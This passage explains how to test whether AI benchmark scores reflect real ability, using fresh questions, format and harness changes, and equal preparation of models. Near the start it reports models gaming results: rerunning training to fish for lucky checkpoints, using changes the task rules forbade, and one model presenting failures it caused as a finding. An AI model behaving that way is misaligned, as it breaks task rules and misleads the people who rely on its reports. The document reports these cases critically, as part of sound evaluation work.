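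Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's figure would be 35 percent on a generous reading, but its method slowed training considerably, and part of the gain came from changes that the task's rules did not allow. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

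The percentages on the two tests measure different things, so the size of the drop from 92.5 to 15 is not meaningful. But the comparison is evidence against treating ARC scores as a measure of general ability, because skill at finding the rule in a few small grids evidently does not guarantee the ability to plan a long research project and interpret noisy results. Coming up with new ideas was not the only difficulty, since newer models that had probably been exposed to the paper still failed to match its results.

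The study is also limited to one research problem, and the human method was a successful one that other people had already published. Many human researchers with the same budget would probably have failed to match it, and the summary does not compare the models with a typical researcher.

A related task produced a very different ranking. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had models try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model, starting from 3,290. The human record was 2,600. Fable 5, the weaker model in Epoch AI's study, was one of the two best, far ahead of most others. No model found a fundamentally new method, and the best results combined techniques similar to published ones. Fable 5 may therefore be much better at improving a known procedure than at inventing one, although with so few research tasks the difference could be luck.

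Epoch AI has also tried models on its own staff's work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 percent of runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the next versions also fell short of the standard for employees, even though they were the top two models on Epoch AI's capability index.

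In one respect, these results understate what models can do. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and the staff now partly automate that step. AI will always look weak on a test made up of work it still fails at, and strong on a benchmark that developers have targeted.

Mathematics provides much more favourable evidence. In 2026, AI systems found proofs for a number of open problems. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* mentions several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that GPT-5.4 Pro solved. An open problem has no answer key to memorise, decrypt or look up, unless someone has solved it in a forgotten paper. A proof is also much harder to fake, because mathematicians or proof-checking software can examine every step. These proofs, which were not part of a benchmark, are stronger evidence of mathematical reasoning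 than any exam score.

Mathematical proofs produced by AI do not show how often it succeeds, because people hear about the problems it solves but rarely about its failed attempts. Software can also check much of a model's work in mathematics, which makes training easier. The proofs show that the best models do more than repeat memorised answers, but not that the same models can run a research project or design a clear chart.

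### Changing one part of the test

Testers can check whether a score predicts useful work by comparing it with measures outside the test. If it doesn't, there could be several causes, which they can narrow down by changing one part of the test at a time.

The simplest change is to write new questions. If a model's score falls from 80 to 60 percent, it may have memorised some of the old answers, but the new questions may also be harder. An older model, trained before the original questions appeared, can help separate the two causes. If its score falls from 70 to 62, greater difficulty probably explains about 8 points of the newer model's drop, which leaves about 12 for memorisation. To test how models learn a long game, Epoch AI looked for a fairly obscure one that the models would be less likely to know from training.

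New questions from the same source can still contain the same unintended clue. Testers can detect such clues by removing the information needed to solve a question and checking whether a system still answers correctly. For example, neural networks solved most RAVEN puzzles when given only the answer options.

Changing the task format shows whether a skill depends on one kind of question. PotARCin did this by asking for five uses of each ARC rule. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked 24 models to write, check and repair logical proofs in a simple notation that software could verify. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 99.5 percent on the AIME, which is graded only on final answers, but it was consistently in the bottom half of the 24 models. On one proof-writing task it scored 6 percent, while o3, which it had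 narrowly beaten on the AIME, scored 22 percent.

Two other models also had nearly equal scores on one test but very different scores on another. DeepSeek 3.1 scored 91.5 percent on MATH-500 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91 percent, but on an easier set of proofs they scored 49 and 94 percent. MATH-500, which grades only final answers, was too easy to separate them.

However, the tests differed in more than the form of the answer. Models had to learn an unfamiliar notation from a short description for the new one, and o4-mini had been able to run Python programs when it got its AIME score. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore built a checker that overlooks small slips in notation and finds the first serious error. They found that leading models often had a good plan for a proof but made mistakes in carrying it out. Models also wrote steps that they rejected as invalid when shown them in isolation,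 so their grasp of a rule varied with the task.

A model's score can depend heavily on the test harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on ARC-AGI-3, but its score on the public games nearly tripled after OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning.

### Giving every model the same preparation

None of these changes addresses the advantage a model gets from extra practice with a type of question. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call such practice "training on the test task". A developer who expects a model to face multiple-choice exams can add many multiple-choice questions to its training data without using any from the exams. This makes comparisons unfair, although it is neither cheating nor contamination. A newer model may beat an older one because it has more knowledge, or because its training included more questions of that kind.

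Outsiders rarely know how much practice a model has had, and they cannot remove it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore give every model the same extra training on relevant examples before testing it. Suppose an older model scores 50 percent and a newer one 65 without this training. If they score 70 and 71 after it, nearly all of the newer model's lead came from familiarity with the task. If they score 62 and 76, most of the lead has another cause.

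When the researchers did this and accounted for the computing used to train each model, the apparent advantage of newer models over older ones disappeared. Some of what had looked like better methods was better preparation for the tests. This does not mean that AI had made no progress, since developers were also training models with far more computing.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about emergence, the apparently sudden arrival of an ability once models reach a certain size. Small models may score no better than chance on a multiple-choice exam because they have not learned to answer in that format. Examples of emergence gradually disappeared as the models trained on the test task. Some of the sudden jumps may therefore have occurred when models learned the format rather than when they acquired the knowledge.

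The method depends heavily on the practice material. For example, the official practice set for MMLU consists largely of reading comprehension, while the test covers knowledge of many subjects. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one mathematics model on several sets of examples and found that its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points.

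Wang and Heckel proposed preparing each model on the test's own questions, without the answers. They first train the model on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. The model then answers each remaining question several times, and the training software rewards the most frequent answer. To check that this did not just fit the models to particular questions, they prepared models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

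Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. In the original reports, those versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. Once all the models had the same preparation, the gap almost disappeared. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a much stronger model's answers and kept its lead.

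Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. Their result is stronger evidence for a weaker claim, that the base model could reach similar scores without the special training. The preparation they use is itself reinforcement learning, and it may bring out the same methods of reasoning that the other researchers' training did. In the *Spurious Rewards* experiments, rewarding this same model for its most common answer raised its MATH-500 score by 27 points. If the preparation does bring out those methods, it closes the gap by giving the base model the same improvement, which could still be a real improvement in reasoning.

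Some differences in score remain after models practice the test format. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose developers had removed text about dangerous biology from the training data. These models did badly on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, but the filter might also have removed examples of multiple-choice questions. The researchers gave a filtered and an unfiltered model the same 98,764 practice documents in that format, none of them chosen to teach dangerous biology. The filtered model still did significantly worse, which suggests that it lacked the knowledge.

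Equal preparation can also show that a low score is misleading. Wang and Heckel tested models on a benchmark that required diagnosing patients from medical records. A base model did poorly at first, but after preparation its accuracy was comparable to doctors'. A hospital planning to use the model without further training should rely on the first score. The second score is more useful to a developer who wants to know what the model could learn to do.

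The table summarises how to interpret each check.

| Check | Evidence for the score | Evidence against it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write fresh questions | The score stays about the same, so memorised answers did not produce it | The score falls, so the model may have memorised answers | The new questions may be harder, or contain the same clues |
| Remove information needed to answer | The score drops to chance, so the questions require that information | The score stays well above chance, so clues or prior knowledge supply some answers | The model may still use the information when it has it |
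| Change the task format | The score holds up, so the skill does not depend on one kind of question | The score falls, so the skill may be narrower than it seemed | The new format may require an additional skill |
| Change the harness | The score holds up, so it depends mostly on the model | The score changes greatly, so memory, tools or instructions matter | The new harness may supply part of the solution |
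| Prepare every model equally | The gap between models remains, so one probably knows more or reasons better | The gap closes, so unequal practice may explain it | The preparation may teach the ability itself, or suit one model better |

Anyone with access to a model can usually make the changes in the first four rows. Equal preparation requires changing the model's parameters, which outsiders can do freely only if the developer has published them. The mathematics models in Wang and Heckel's main comparison had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. For the leading commercial models, where the question of practice matters most, only the developers can run the equal-preparation check properly.
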